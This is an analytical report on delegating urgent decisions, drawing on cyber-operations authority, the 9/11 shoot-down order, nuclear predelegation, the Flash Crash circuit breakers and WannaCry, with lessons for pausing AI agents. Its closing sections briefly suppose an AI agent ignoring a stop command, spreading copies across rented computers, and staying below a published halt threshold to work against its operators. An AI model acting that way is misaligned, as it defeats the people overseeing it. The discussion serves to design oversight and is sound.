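Gary Corn made the fullest public case for the change in *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology* (2021). He had been the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, so he had seen the old system from the side of the people waiting for approval. He starts from the premise that failing to decide is also a decision, with its own risks. Under a consensus rule, a department can block action just by withholding agreement, and nobody has to answer for the result. Corn regards this separation of power from responsibility as a design flaw.

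Corn argues that better technology can make the problem worse. Cautious officials can always find a reason to wait for more information, and officials in Washington are tempted to use instant communications to manage operations from afar. He also expects the time available to shrink as automated attacks and defences act in nanoseconds, whereas deliberation over cyber operations before 2018 had taken months or years. He would give each decision to the official best placed to make it, hold that person accountable, and treat the other departments as advisers without a veto.

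Corn's best example is a years-long dispute among officials over whether secret military cyber operations counted as covert action, which by long-standing policy belongs to the CIA. Congress settled the question in a 2018 law and complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations". The example supports his complaint about delay, but delegation was only part of the solution, because a defense secretary with delegated authority would have faced the same legal doubt until Congress removed it.

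### The case for review

Other departments often know things that the military does not. A server that an enemy uses may be in an allied country, whose government will want a warning. An attack may also end an intelligence agency's years of surveillance of that server. In 2016, according to a *Washington Post* report the following year, a planned operation against Islamic State's online propaganda set off a long argument in Washington over whether to tell the allies whose territory held some of the servers. Defence officials were concerned about delay, while diplomats and intelligence officers worried about harming relationships they would need again.

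Curlee argues, without discussing cyber operations, that diplomatic options can drop out before the president sees them if the Pentagon plans without the State Department, and that a department acting alone can destroy intelligence access that took years to build. She quotes the Washington Institute for Near East Policy's judgement that a lean process can be fast and bold but often overlooks things. The institute's example was the 2026 war with Iran, when planners had not prepared for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Adams-Smith gives a smaller example from the same year, in which the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security deployed anti-drone technology without coordinating it, and aviation officials had to close the airspace over El Paso.

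Corn accepts that some objections are sound and that doing nothing is sometimes the best choice, provided somebody chooses it deliberately. The two sides disagree about how many of the objections under PPD-20 were sound. This is hard to settle because the records are secret and, as Corn concedes, only the people involved can know their motives. The answer probably also varies with the operation, since review is worth more when the effects could spread to third countries or cannot be undone, and less when the target will soon move.

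### What the public evidence shows

There is good evidence that the military carried out more cyber operations after 2018. Corn cites the defence of that year's midterm elections, when Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet access of a Russian company that spread propaganda online, and the command's statement that it had since carried out dozens of operations. This evidence does not show how much harm the operations prevented. Corn also gives no approval times under the new rules to compare with the months or years under the old ones, and he says the memorandum's secrecy makes it hard to judge whether it strikes the right balance.

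The SolarWinds breach counts against the stronger claim that faster operations would deter attackers. The intruders entered the company's systems about a year after NSPM-13 and stayed undetected until late 2020, so delegated authority to strike back was no use against them before then. The episode suggests that approval time was not the main constraint on American cyber defence. It does not show that the memorandum failed, since it was never meant to detect espionage through software updates.

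Later presidents have kept the delegation. *CyberScoop* reported in November 2022 that a review under Biden would leave the Pentagon with most of its powers, after the State Department had sought a larger say. According to Nextgov/FCW, the second Trump administration planned to revisit NSPM-13 along with PPD-41, and the people it spoke to expected a more aggressive approach. Defense One (2026) reported that the administration, in its March 2026 cyber strategy, credited cyber forces with contributing to the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That is the government's own account, and the Maduro raid followed months of planning, so the raid provides little evidence about the value of quick approval.

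In August 2026 Trump extended delegation to cyber operations by private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a federally controlled programme in which they may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, hold delegated authority over the programme. They and the Homeland Security Council are to write the procedures for reviewing operations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the memorandum has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot see all of its limits.

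Under PPD-20, an operation of this kind could have needed the Cabinet's agreement. Now two officials below Cabinet rank can oversee it and a contractor can carry it out, which should be much faster. It also means that if a company strikes the wrong server, or one belonging to a foreign government, US diplomats may first hear of it from the affected country.

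## The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 the US government had to decide within minutes whether to shoot down hijacked US airliners. Vice President Dick Cheney gave permission between 10:10 and 10:15 a.m. By then the last of the four hijacked planes had crashed, and the fighter pilots then guarding Washington and New York never received the order. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, worked from tapes, logs and radar data, so it could establish which steps took most of the time.

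### When the military heard of each flight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls civil air traffic, while NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, defends the airspace. NORAD's north-eastern sector had four armed fighters ready to launch that morning, two in Massachusetts and two in Virginia. To get help from the fighters, controllers had to report a hijacking up to FAA headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort. The command centre would then seek approval from the defense secretary's office and send orders through NORAD. These rules rested on the assumptions that a hijacked plane would be easy to find, that there would be time to go through the hierarchy, and that the hijackers did not intend to crash.

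| Flight | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Sector first hears of the flight | Gap | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 13 minutes | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:55 | 9:03 | 8 minutes | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34 | 13 minutes | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 35 minutes | 10:03 |

The only useful warning came from controllers in Boston, who bypassed the procedure instead of waiting for FAA headquarters to act on American 11. They tried a base that no longer had fighters, then reached the north-eastern sector nine minutes before the plane hit the World Trade Center. The sector's commander asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch fighters, and Arnold told him to go ahead and "get authorities later". The fighters were in the air at 8:53, about six minutes after the crash.

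Much of the delay with American 77 was in detection. Controllers in Indianapolis lost the plane on radar at 8:56, assumed it had crashed and searched to the west while it flew east for 36 minutes. The air defense sector learned that the plane was missing only by chance, during a call about another flight.

The longest gap came with the last plane, United 93, when everyone already knew that hijackers were crashing planes into buildings. FAA headquarters heard about the flight by 9:34, 29 minutes before it crashed. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to ring a nearby base themselves. They were told that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the FAA's national command centre asked headquarters about fighters again, and an official there replied that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters asked the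 military for help with the flight.

NORAD officials later gave a very different account, testifying in 2003 that the FAA had warned them about United 93 at 9:16, which would have given them 47 minutes to react. But at 9:16 the flight was still proceeding normally. Agencies' own statements about how fast they responded are therefore weak evidence until someone checks them against the logs.

### Three calls and one order

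The agencies had ways to talk to each other, and by 9:30 a.m. the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each opened a conference call.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 9:20 | FAA headquarters opens a hijacking call, which the Pentagon monitors only now and then |
| 9:25 | The White House opens a video conference, which the FAA joins at 9:40 |
| 9:29 | The Pentagon's command centre opens a call without the FAA |
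| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Cheney authorises fighters to engage an incoming plane |
| 10:14 to 10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly relays this to the Pentagon's command centre |
| 10:17 | An FAA representative joins the Pentagon's call |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the north-eastern sector |

Before 10:00, none of these calls included the right officials from both the FAA and the military. Pentagon operators tried to add the FAA to their call but had equipment problems and trouble finding secure phone numbers. An FAA representative joined 48 minutes after the call opened, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers. Nobody passed information from the White House conference to the command centre during the conference's first hour.

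A much simpler link, a hotline from the control tower at Reagan National Airport to the Secret Service, worked. At 9:33 a tower supervisor used it to report an aircraft coming towards the White House, and agents had Cheney out of his chair within about three minutes. The hotline connected someone who could see the plane with people who could act without asking anyone else.

Cheney decided almost instantly, in what his chief of staff compared to the time a batter takes to decide to swing. Cheney said he was relying on an earlier conversation with President George W. Bush, but the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* quotes the Commission's co-chairman, Lee Hamilton, telling reporters that there was "no documentary evidence" of one. Bush confirmed the order in a call that began at 10:18.

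The order failed in execution. It took between 16 and 21 minutes to reach the sector, whose commander did not pass it on because he was unsure of its ramifications. His officers did not know how the pilots should apply it. The pilots' only instructions were to identify the type and tail number of any suspicious plane. At 10:39 Cheney told the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that he understood the pilots had already shot down "a couple of aircraft".

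Meanwhile, the Secret Service had gone outside the chain of command to ask the Air National Guard for help. Guard pilots who took off near Washington from 10:42 onwards had permission to decide for themselves whether to fire, while the NORAD fighters also circling the capital did not. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew about the Guard pilots that morning.

It's possible that nobody had needed to ask Cheney at all. In the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, an early research paper from 2003, staff noted that NORAD's commander could already declare an aircraft hostile and order an attack on it. The rules had been written with foreign attackers in mind, but nothing in them clearly excluded a threat from inside the country. On the day, officers were too uncertain to use any such power. When NORAD's western sector asked at 10:11 which rules applied, regional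 headquarters answered that peacetime rules were still in force, and repeated this at 10:26. (The memo also has the Pentagon logging Cheney's clearance at 10:12, two minutes earlier than in the final report. The Commission gave the times of that call a margin of three minutes either way.)

### Planes that were no threat

The military also spent part of the morning pursuing a plane that no longer existed. At 9:21 the FAA told the sector that American 11, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still flying and heading for Washington. The sector launched the Virginia fighters to intercept it. They flew out over the ocean, partly because of a misleading flight plan, and were about 150 miles from the Pentagon when American 77 hit it.

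At 9:41 controllers in Boston reported Delta 1989 as a possible hijacking because, like the first two hijacked planes, it was a Boeing 767 on a long flight out of Boston. It had not been hijacked. Its crew never turned off the transponder, the device that identifies a plane to radar, so it was the easiest suspect to track, and the sector followed it until it landed safely.

The plane that Cheney first gave permission to attack was probably United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service was relying on the FAA's projection of its path. At about 10:30, officials reported another hijacked plane only five to ten miles away. Believing he had a minute or two, Cheney again gave the order to attack, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter.

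A faster chain of command would have made such mistakes more dangerous. A pilot close enough to fire would probably have recognised a helicopter, but Delta 1989 looked like a plane that hijackers might have taken. Its passengers' safety would have depended on the pilot, or somebody on the ground, taking time to check.

### Authority to shoot after the attacks

Within weeks, Bush had delegated the decision to two "midlevel" Air Force generals, who could order the military to shoot down an airliner threatening an American city without asking him first (Schmitt, 2001, *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*). NORAD's commander, Ralph Eberhart, said they would do so only as a last resort, with an attack seconds away and no time to reach him or the president. A White House spokesman added that the plane would have to be nose down and endangering Americans (Indiana Daily Student, 2001,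 *generals now able to down airplanes*).

Fox News (2015) reported that NORAD's spokesman described the generals as regional commanders and declined to discuss particular situations because doing so would reveal too much about military planning. On 11 September the commander for the continental United States was Arnold, a major general, two ranks below Eberhart. These accounts concern the rules in September 2001, which may have changed since.

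This comes close to a pre-delegated decision, but the trigger is loosely defined, because a general still has to judge that an attack is seconds away. The change would not have saved any of the four planes' targets, because the sector heard about the flights too late. It might have mattered if the passengers of United 93 had not fought back. The Commission estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, 8 to 18 minutes before Cheney's order reached the sector. If Arnold had already been authorised, the sector would have had 6 to 16 minutes after its first notice of the flight to find the plane and get fighters to it.

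### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

Presidents had delegated a far more destructive decision during the Cold War. The National Security Archive published the first documentary proof in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Dwight Eisenhower had authorised top commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if there was no time or no way to get the president's decision.

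The triggers were specific and included a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, and a major assault on large American forces abroad, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. A 1957 draft also limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use at once, according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*.

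Eisenhower went over the wording himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He expected only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions, and he had the Pentagon brief them to make sure they all understood the text the same way. The officers of the north-eastern sector had no such preparation in 2001. Despite Eisenhower's care, the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have answered a tank invasion with nuclear weapons.

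Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available but never used by mistake. Feaver and Geers call this the always-never dilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Delegating launch authority lets commanders respond even if an enemy kills the president or cuts the phone lines. But a commander who can launch without the president must have everything needed to issue a valid order, so people further down the chain can't tell whether that order is authorised. The United States reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of this authority in 1976.

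### False warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack for a test had somehow fed into the live warning system. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes from the data's first appearance to be confident that no attack was under way. Robert Gates, a former NSC staff member, said a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so the check could have taken longer than the president had to decide.

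People caught the error because they had a second source. A 1980 U.S. Senate report describes how the system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile. Radar operators saw nothing, and relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to doubt the alarm from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In the meantime, the military took reversible steps, launching ten fighters and the president's airborne command post without the president on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but an official memo released by the National Security Archive contradicts this.

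In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip produced more false reports of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. (Gates writes that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came within a minute of waking President Jimmy Carter over 2,200 reported missiles. The National Security Archive dates that night to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980.) In a memo quoted by Time, the defense secretary, Harold Brown, warned Carter that automated warnings would mislead them again but said there was "no chance" of "irretrievable actions". The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same error during a real crisis, or alongside a Soviet missile test, could have gone much worse.

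A standing call could work well when its members had rehearsed it. On 14 March 1980, the projected path of a Soviet test missile appeared to include Alaska. According to a memo released by the National Security Archive, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, joined the call within one minute, and the call ended about five minutes later, once officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. Unlike in 2001, everyone needed for the assessment was already on the list of participants.

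The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983, when its satellites reported a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report an attack (UPI, 2019), because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. An automatic response to the same warning would not have allowed for that reasoning.

These cases limit the argument for speed. Delay can let an attack succeed, but acting on a false warning can kill people who were never in danger, or start a war. A government that delegates such a decision has to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from delay, and it cannot undo shooting down an airliner or launching a missile.

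### What carries over to software

Feaver and Geers considered in 2017 whether cyber defenders should have similar authority. They saw the same pressures of speed, surprise and technical complexity that had led presidents to delegate authority to use nuclear weapons, but also two large differences. A ballistic missile has a "return address", whereas hackers hide behind other people's computers. The effects of a cyber-attack are also often temporary, which weakens the argument for taking risks to stop one.

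They therefore favoured delegating defence over delegating retaliation. A defender can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it. After an intrusion into military networks in 2008, the Pentagon banned portable flash drives worldwide without being certain who was responsible. Retaliation requires much more knowledge, because the attacking computer may also be running a hospital's services in another country.

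The FAA made two defensive decisions on 11 September. At 9:25, while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea, its national command centre stopped all take-offs. At 9:42 the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every plane in the air to land, and about 4,500 did. Sliney did not have to work out which planes had been hijacked, and the airlines could fly again later. CISA's 2020 order to disconnect SolarWinds' Orion software had the same advantages, as would a temporary stop to every copy of a misbehaving AI agent.

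A general stop works only on those who obey it, though. United 93 flew on for 21 minutes after Sliney's order. If an AI agent ignored a stop command, somebody would still have to find the machines it was running on. This could be harder than finding an airliner, which is in one place and has a number on its tail, because an agent may run as many copies on rented computers, beside the work of ordinary customers. A defender in a hurry could easily shut down a harmless program by mistake, just as Delta 1989 was wrongly thought to be hijacked.

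A reversible shutdown can still cause harm. Patients can suffer while a hospital's computers are off, even if every machine later restarts. Undoing an action can also take much longer than the action itself, as it did after the CrowdStrike update. The nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger of most software shutdowns, but it fits better where a shutdown could interrupt medical care or power.

The notification problem applies more directly to AI incidents. The AI company would often be in the FAA's position, because its engineers would see the trouble first and its executives would have to agree before anyone called the government. A government that relied on the company's monitoring would also lack a second, independent source like the one that exposed the false alarm of 1979.

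## The 2010 stock-market crash and automatic trading halts

US stock exchanges halt trading automatically when share prices fall far enough, without anyone having to approve it. The exchanges' computers only compare the current level of an index with the previous day's, whereas the generals who gained authority over airliners in 2001 still had to judge whether an attack was seconds away. Most of today's rules date from the years after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

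### The collapse of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been slipping all day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract, traded on the CME exchange in Chicago, that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company left the selling to a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, described this order in their joint report.

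A rule like that can make a panic worse. When frightened traders sell, or pass contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rises and the program sells faster, even if there are no more real buyers than before.

Five days after the crash, the SEC's chairman told Congress how share prices had moved, in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010). The Dow Jones index was down 3.9% for the day at 2:42 p.m. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes and was down 9.16% at 2:47. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

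Some individual shares fell much further. Procter & Gamble lost about 37%, and another share opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40. The penny trades probably came from "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that dealers post as placeholders and never expect anyone to accept. Several firms that normally buy had withdrawn, so automatic orders to sell at the best available price were filled at the placeholder prices. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped those trades.

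### Why no regulator could have acted in time

The worst of the fall took five minutes, while even the well-rehearsed missile call of March 1980 took about six. The markets' regulators had no open line in 2010. The SEC asked for one only after the crash, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, set it up. On the day of the crash, the SEC and CFTC issued a joint statement about unusual trading that "took place briefly this afternoon" (SEC, 2010).

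Even with an open line, no one would have known what was going wrong. Investors made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m., and the SEC's early work included looking for a typing error or a hacker. Almost a month later, regulators had still not pinpointed the cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At SEC forum, experts clash over high-speed trading’s role in ‘flash crash’* (2010). The agencies' staff published preliminary findings after twelve days and the full report on 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010), 148 days after a crash that had lasted minutes. Schapiro later told Marketplace (2011) that it took several months to reconstruct the day second by second.

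The exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker, but the Dow had to fall 10% to trigger it. Even a slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading, because the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

### Five seconds in Chicago

CME had a much faster brake on its own market. At about 2:45 p.m. its computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

*The Flash Crash*, a study in the *Journal of Finance*, explains how this worked. CME's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, checked whether there were too few waiting orders to prevent an excessive price move. For the E-mini, this meant a move of more than six index points in either direction, or a little over half a per cent at the time. If there were too few, the engine entered a "reserve state", in which traders could place, change or cancel orders but no trade went through. This gave buyers time to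 arrive before the next sale set a new price.

According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, the engine in the current version also calculates the price at which trading would resume before it ends the pause. If that price is outside a widened range, the engine extends the pause by another interval, up to a fixed number of times.

According to testimony from CME Group, the E-mini stopped falling at the pause and then rallied, while shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. The Dow reached its low about two minutes later. CME was praising its own product, and buyers might have returned to the futures market anyway. But the two markets had moved almost together until then, which makes coincidence less likely. CME Group (2010) later urged regulators to require similar pauses in the share markets.

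The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a different kind of safeguard. When a share's price moved too far, the exchange temporarily switched the share from automatic to manual trading so that a dealer could look for buyers. Other exchanges kept trading the share automatically, and orders went to them. Schapiro reported a dispute over whether these switches had driven buyers away from the market or attracted them.

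After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the collapse. The cancellations affected 286 securities.

### Setting the thresholds

In 2012 the exchanges lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts. They had already changed these thresholds several times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The working group consisted of US exchanges and FINRA, advised by trading and investment firms.

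| Rules from | Falls that stop trading | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (12% and 19%) | the Dow's 22.6% fall on 19 October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | the old point values had become too small |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | halts in October 1997 that most people thought unnecessary |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | the Flash Crash, which missed the 10% trigger |

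The thresholds for halting trading were set in points, so as the Dow rose, smaller percentage falls were enough to trigger them. On 27 October 1997 trading stopped after a fall of only 4.5%. Falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, but prices fell again and the market closed early for the day. SEC staff found little evidence that buyers had run out. The second threshold was close to the first, so the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell before trading stopped.

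Under the current rules, a fall in the index of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A computer checks the index every second and sends the signal to the exchanges, so the decision is fully delegated in advance.

Market-wide halts don't help when a single share collapses on its own. The SEC's first response was a temporary rule that stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes after a sharp price move. The exchanges later replaced it with "limit up/limit down" price bands, which are based on each share's recent average price. No trade can take place outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

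The third change was the market access rule for brokers, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires firms that send orders to an exchange to control the risks to themselves and to everyone else, as Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains. The rule is meant to catch bad orders before they reach the market.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US share trader, was the first firm the SEC punished under this rule. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order router, the program that passes orders to exchanges, could no longer recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a copy of the regulator's announcement, reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

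By the time the orders stopped, Knight had mistakenly bought a net position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, according to Courthouse News. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. If that loss had built up evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million.

The SEC found that before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. The firm also had a risk-monitoring tool and preset limits on the capital it could commit. But Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool was not connected to the system that sent orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders. They kept going out while technicians looked for the fault.

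The fault could therefore have been detected immediately, and most of the delay came from working out what was wrong while the system kept running. An automatic stop at the capital limit would have let the technicians find the fault with the router off. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because one firm's mistaken trades did not pull the whole index down by 7%.

### The disorderly halts of August 2015

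On 24 August 2015, the price bands for single shares triggered many trading halts soon after US markets opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Exchange-traded products are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. The 327 products halted more than three times each on average, while 80% of all exchange-traded products did not halt at all.

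A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders can compare the two. That morning, the NYSE's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares underlying the funds. Several separate safeguards, all working as designed, together left traders without the prices they needed. Some funds then traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

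But the delayed openings can't be the full explanation. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq share had opened on schedule.

### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The 7% halt was first triggered when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. It stopped the market four times in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
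|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked. Each one stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. By then the exchanges had a standing channel for coordinating. On each of the four days, the NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index had fallen 7%, and kept it open until everything was trading again.

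CME was the exception because it did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt on the call and stopped trading in the related futures by hand, about a minute late. Investors traded about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. A minute is very fast for a human response, but it is twelve times as long as the entire 2010 pause.

The halts are meant to prevent disorderly selling, not to hold prices up, so the market's further fall after each one does not mean they failed. The MWCB Working Group measured how much quoted prices jumped from one second to the next. The jumps were unusually large on the four days with halts, but after trading resumed they shrank to roughly the level of other turbulent days that spring. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. However, its members run the market, and they could not observe the same mornings without a halt.

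*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used difference-in-differences, which compares the change after an event with the change in a baseline group. Such a group is hard to find when trading in every US share stops at once. The study found that prices were more volatile, and the gap between buying and selling prices wider, immediately after trading reopened. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the worst-hit shares. The study concluded that the halts helped overall, as did *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body.

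### Selling before the door closes

An expected trading halt may bring forward the selling it is meant to interrupt, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared identical model markets with and without a circuit breaker. In the market with one, volatility and trading rose sharply as prices approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. They found the same pattern in real data, which MIT Sloan describes as transactions in S&P futures from 2013 to 2020. Circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off, depending on the circumstances.

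The MWCB Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and found none at 7% or 13%. The index fell no further than 6.07% on 11 March, and on 16 March it stopped short of the 13% threshold. This evidence is thin because the index fell by 6% or more on only five days, and on four of them it reached 7%. Three of those four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and one came after a single second, which left no time for traders to rush to sell before the halt. Only 11 and 18 March provide much evidence of how traders behave near the 7% threshold. The futures data in Chen and colleagues' study are more convincing because they cover seven years.

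Studies from outside the United States report worse results. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to steady the market, delayed the search for a fair price and added to volatility. Individual investors dominate trading there, so the result may not apply to the United States. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a few shares that rose to their daily price ceiling during a market collapse. On one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

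Changing what triggers a halt may reduce the problem. In the mathematical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, prices are drawn less strongly toward a halt triggered by volatility than toward one triggered by the size of the fall.

### Four conditions for an automatic halt

An automatic halt needs to be short and reversible, with a trigger that a machine can measure, an operator able to stop the whole system, and a rehearsed way of starting again. US share trading now meets these four conditions reasonably well, but AI incidents usually meet only some of them.

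The fall in the S&P 500 is a public, undisputed number. An AI company can also count some things exactly, such as an agent's spending, running time, copies and connections to outside machines, and any of these could serve as a trigger. Whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions is much harder to measure. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, a person still reviewed the automatic flag before the run ended. A published threshold also has a more serious drawback than the magnet effect in markets, because an agent working against its operators could stay below it.

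A developer whose model runs only on its own computers can stop every copy itself, which no single exchange can do for US share trading. That trading has many operators, who act together only because they follow the same signal. They did not act together when CME halted late in 2020 or when orders left the NYSE in 2010. Once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, no operator can stop all the copies and no common signal reaches them.

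A fifteen-minute trading halt does little harm to most investors, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards. Pausing an agent that writes software also does little harm, unless the agent is halfway through changing a live system. But a pause can't take back data that an agent has already copied to someone else's computer, so in many AI incidents it would only limit further harm.

Exchanges practise restarting trading as well as stopping it. They run tests four times a year, and preparations for one in 2019 revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for opening on the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the four halts. AI companies could hold similar tests, but somebody would have to find the fault before an agent could safely restart. A market can reopen before anyone knows why it fell, because the traders have had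 time to think and new buyers may have arrived. The E-mini restarted after five seconds, months before regulators could explain the crash. An agent that restarts that quickly will probably have the same instructions and the same fault. A halt that a machine begins in a second could therefore last for days, and the agent's users would need another way to work in the meantime.

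## WannaCry in 2017 and the PHP flaws of 2026

WannaCry was a computer worm that spread around the world on Friday 12 May 2017, encrypting files and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. It exploited a flaw in Windows on machines whose owners had not installed the fix Microsoft had released 59 days earlier. In Britain it did most of its damage in the National Health Service (NHS). Nobody can halt the internet as an exchange halts trading, but that afternoon a researcher accidentally triggered an off switch in the worm. COBR, the British government's crisis committee, met about a day later.

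### Friday 12 May 2017, hour by hour

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives a timeline of the day in the NHS, and Smart's *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) adds the account of the health system's chief information officer. Before encrypting anything, each copy of the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at the network company Cisco found that the first of these attempts was at 08:24 British time, before the NHS timeline starts.

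| British time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:24 | Infected machines start looking up the web address |
| Shortly before 10:00 | Cisco's decoy machines record a rise in scanning |
| Late morning | The first hospital trusts report problems |
| 13:06 | NHS England's emergency team hears of the attack |
| 14:30 to about 16:30 | A researcher registers the address, which stops further encryption |
| 16:00 | NHS England declares a major incident, with 16 trusts reporting attacks |
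| 16:55 | NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sends technical advice to the whole NHS |
| 17:00 | NHS England takes part in a briefing with the health secretary |
| After 18:23 | The researcher learns what the registration did |
| 18:45 | Officials settle that NHS England will lead the response |

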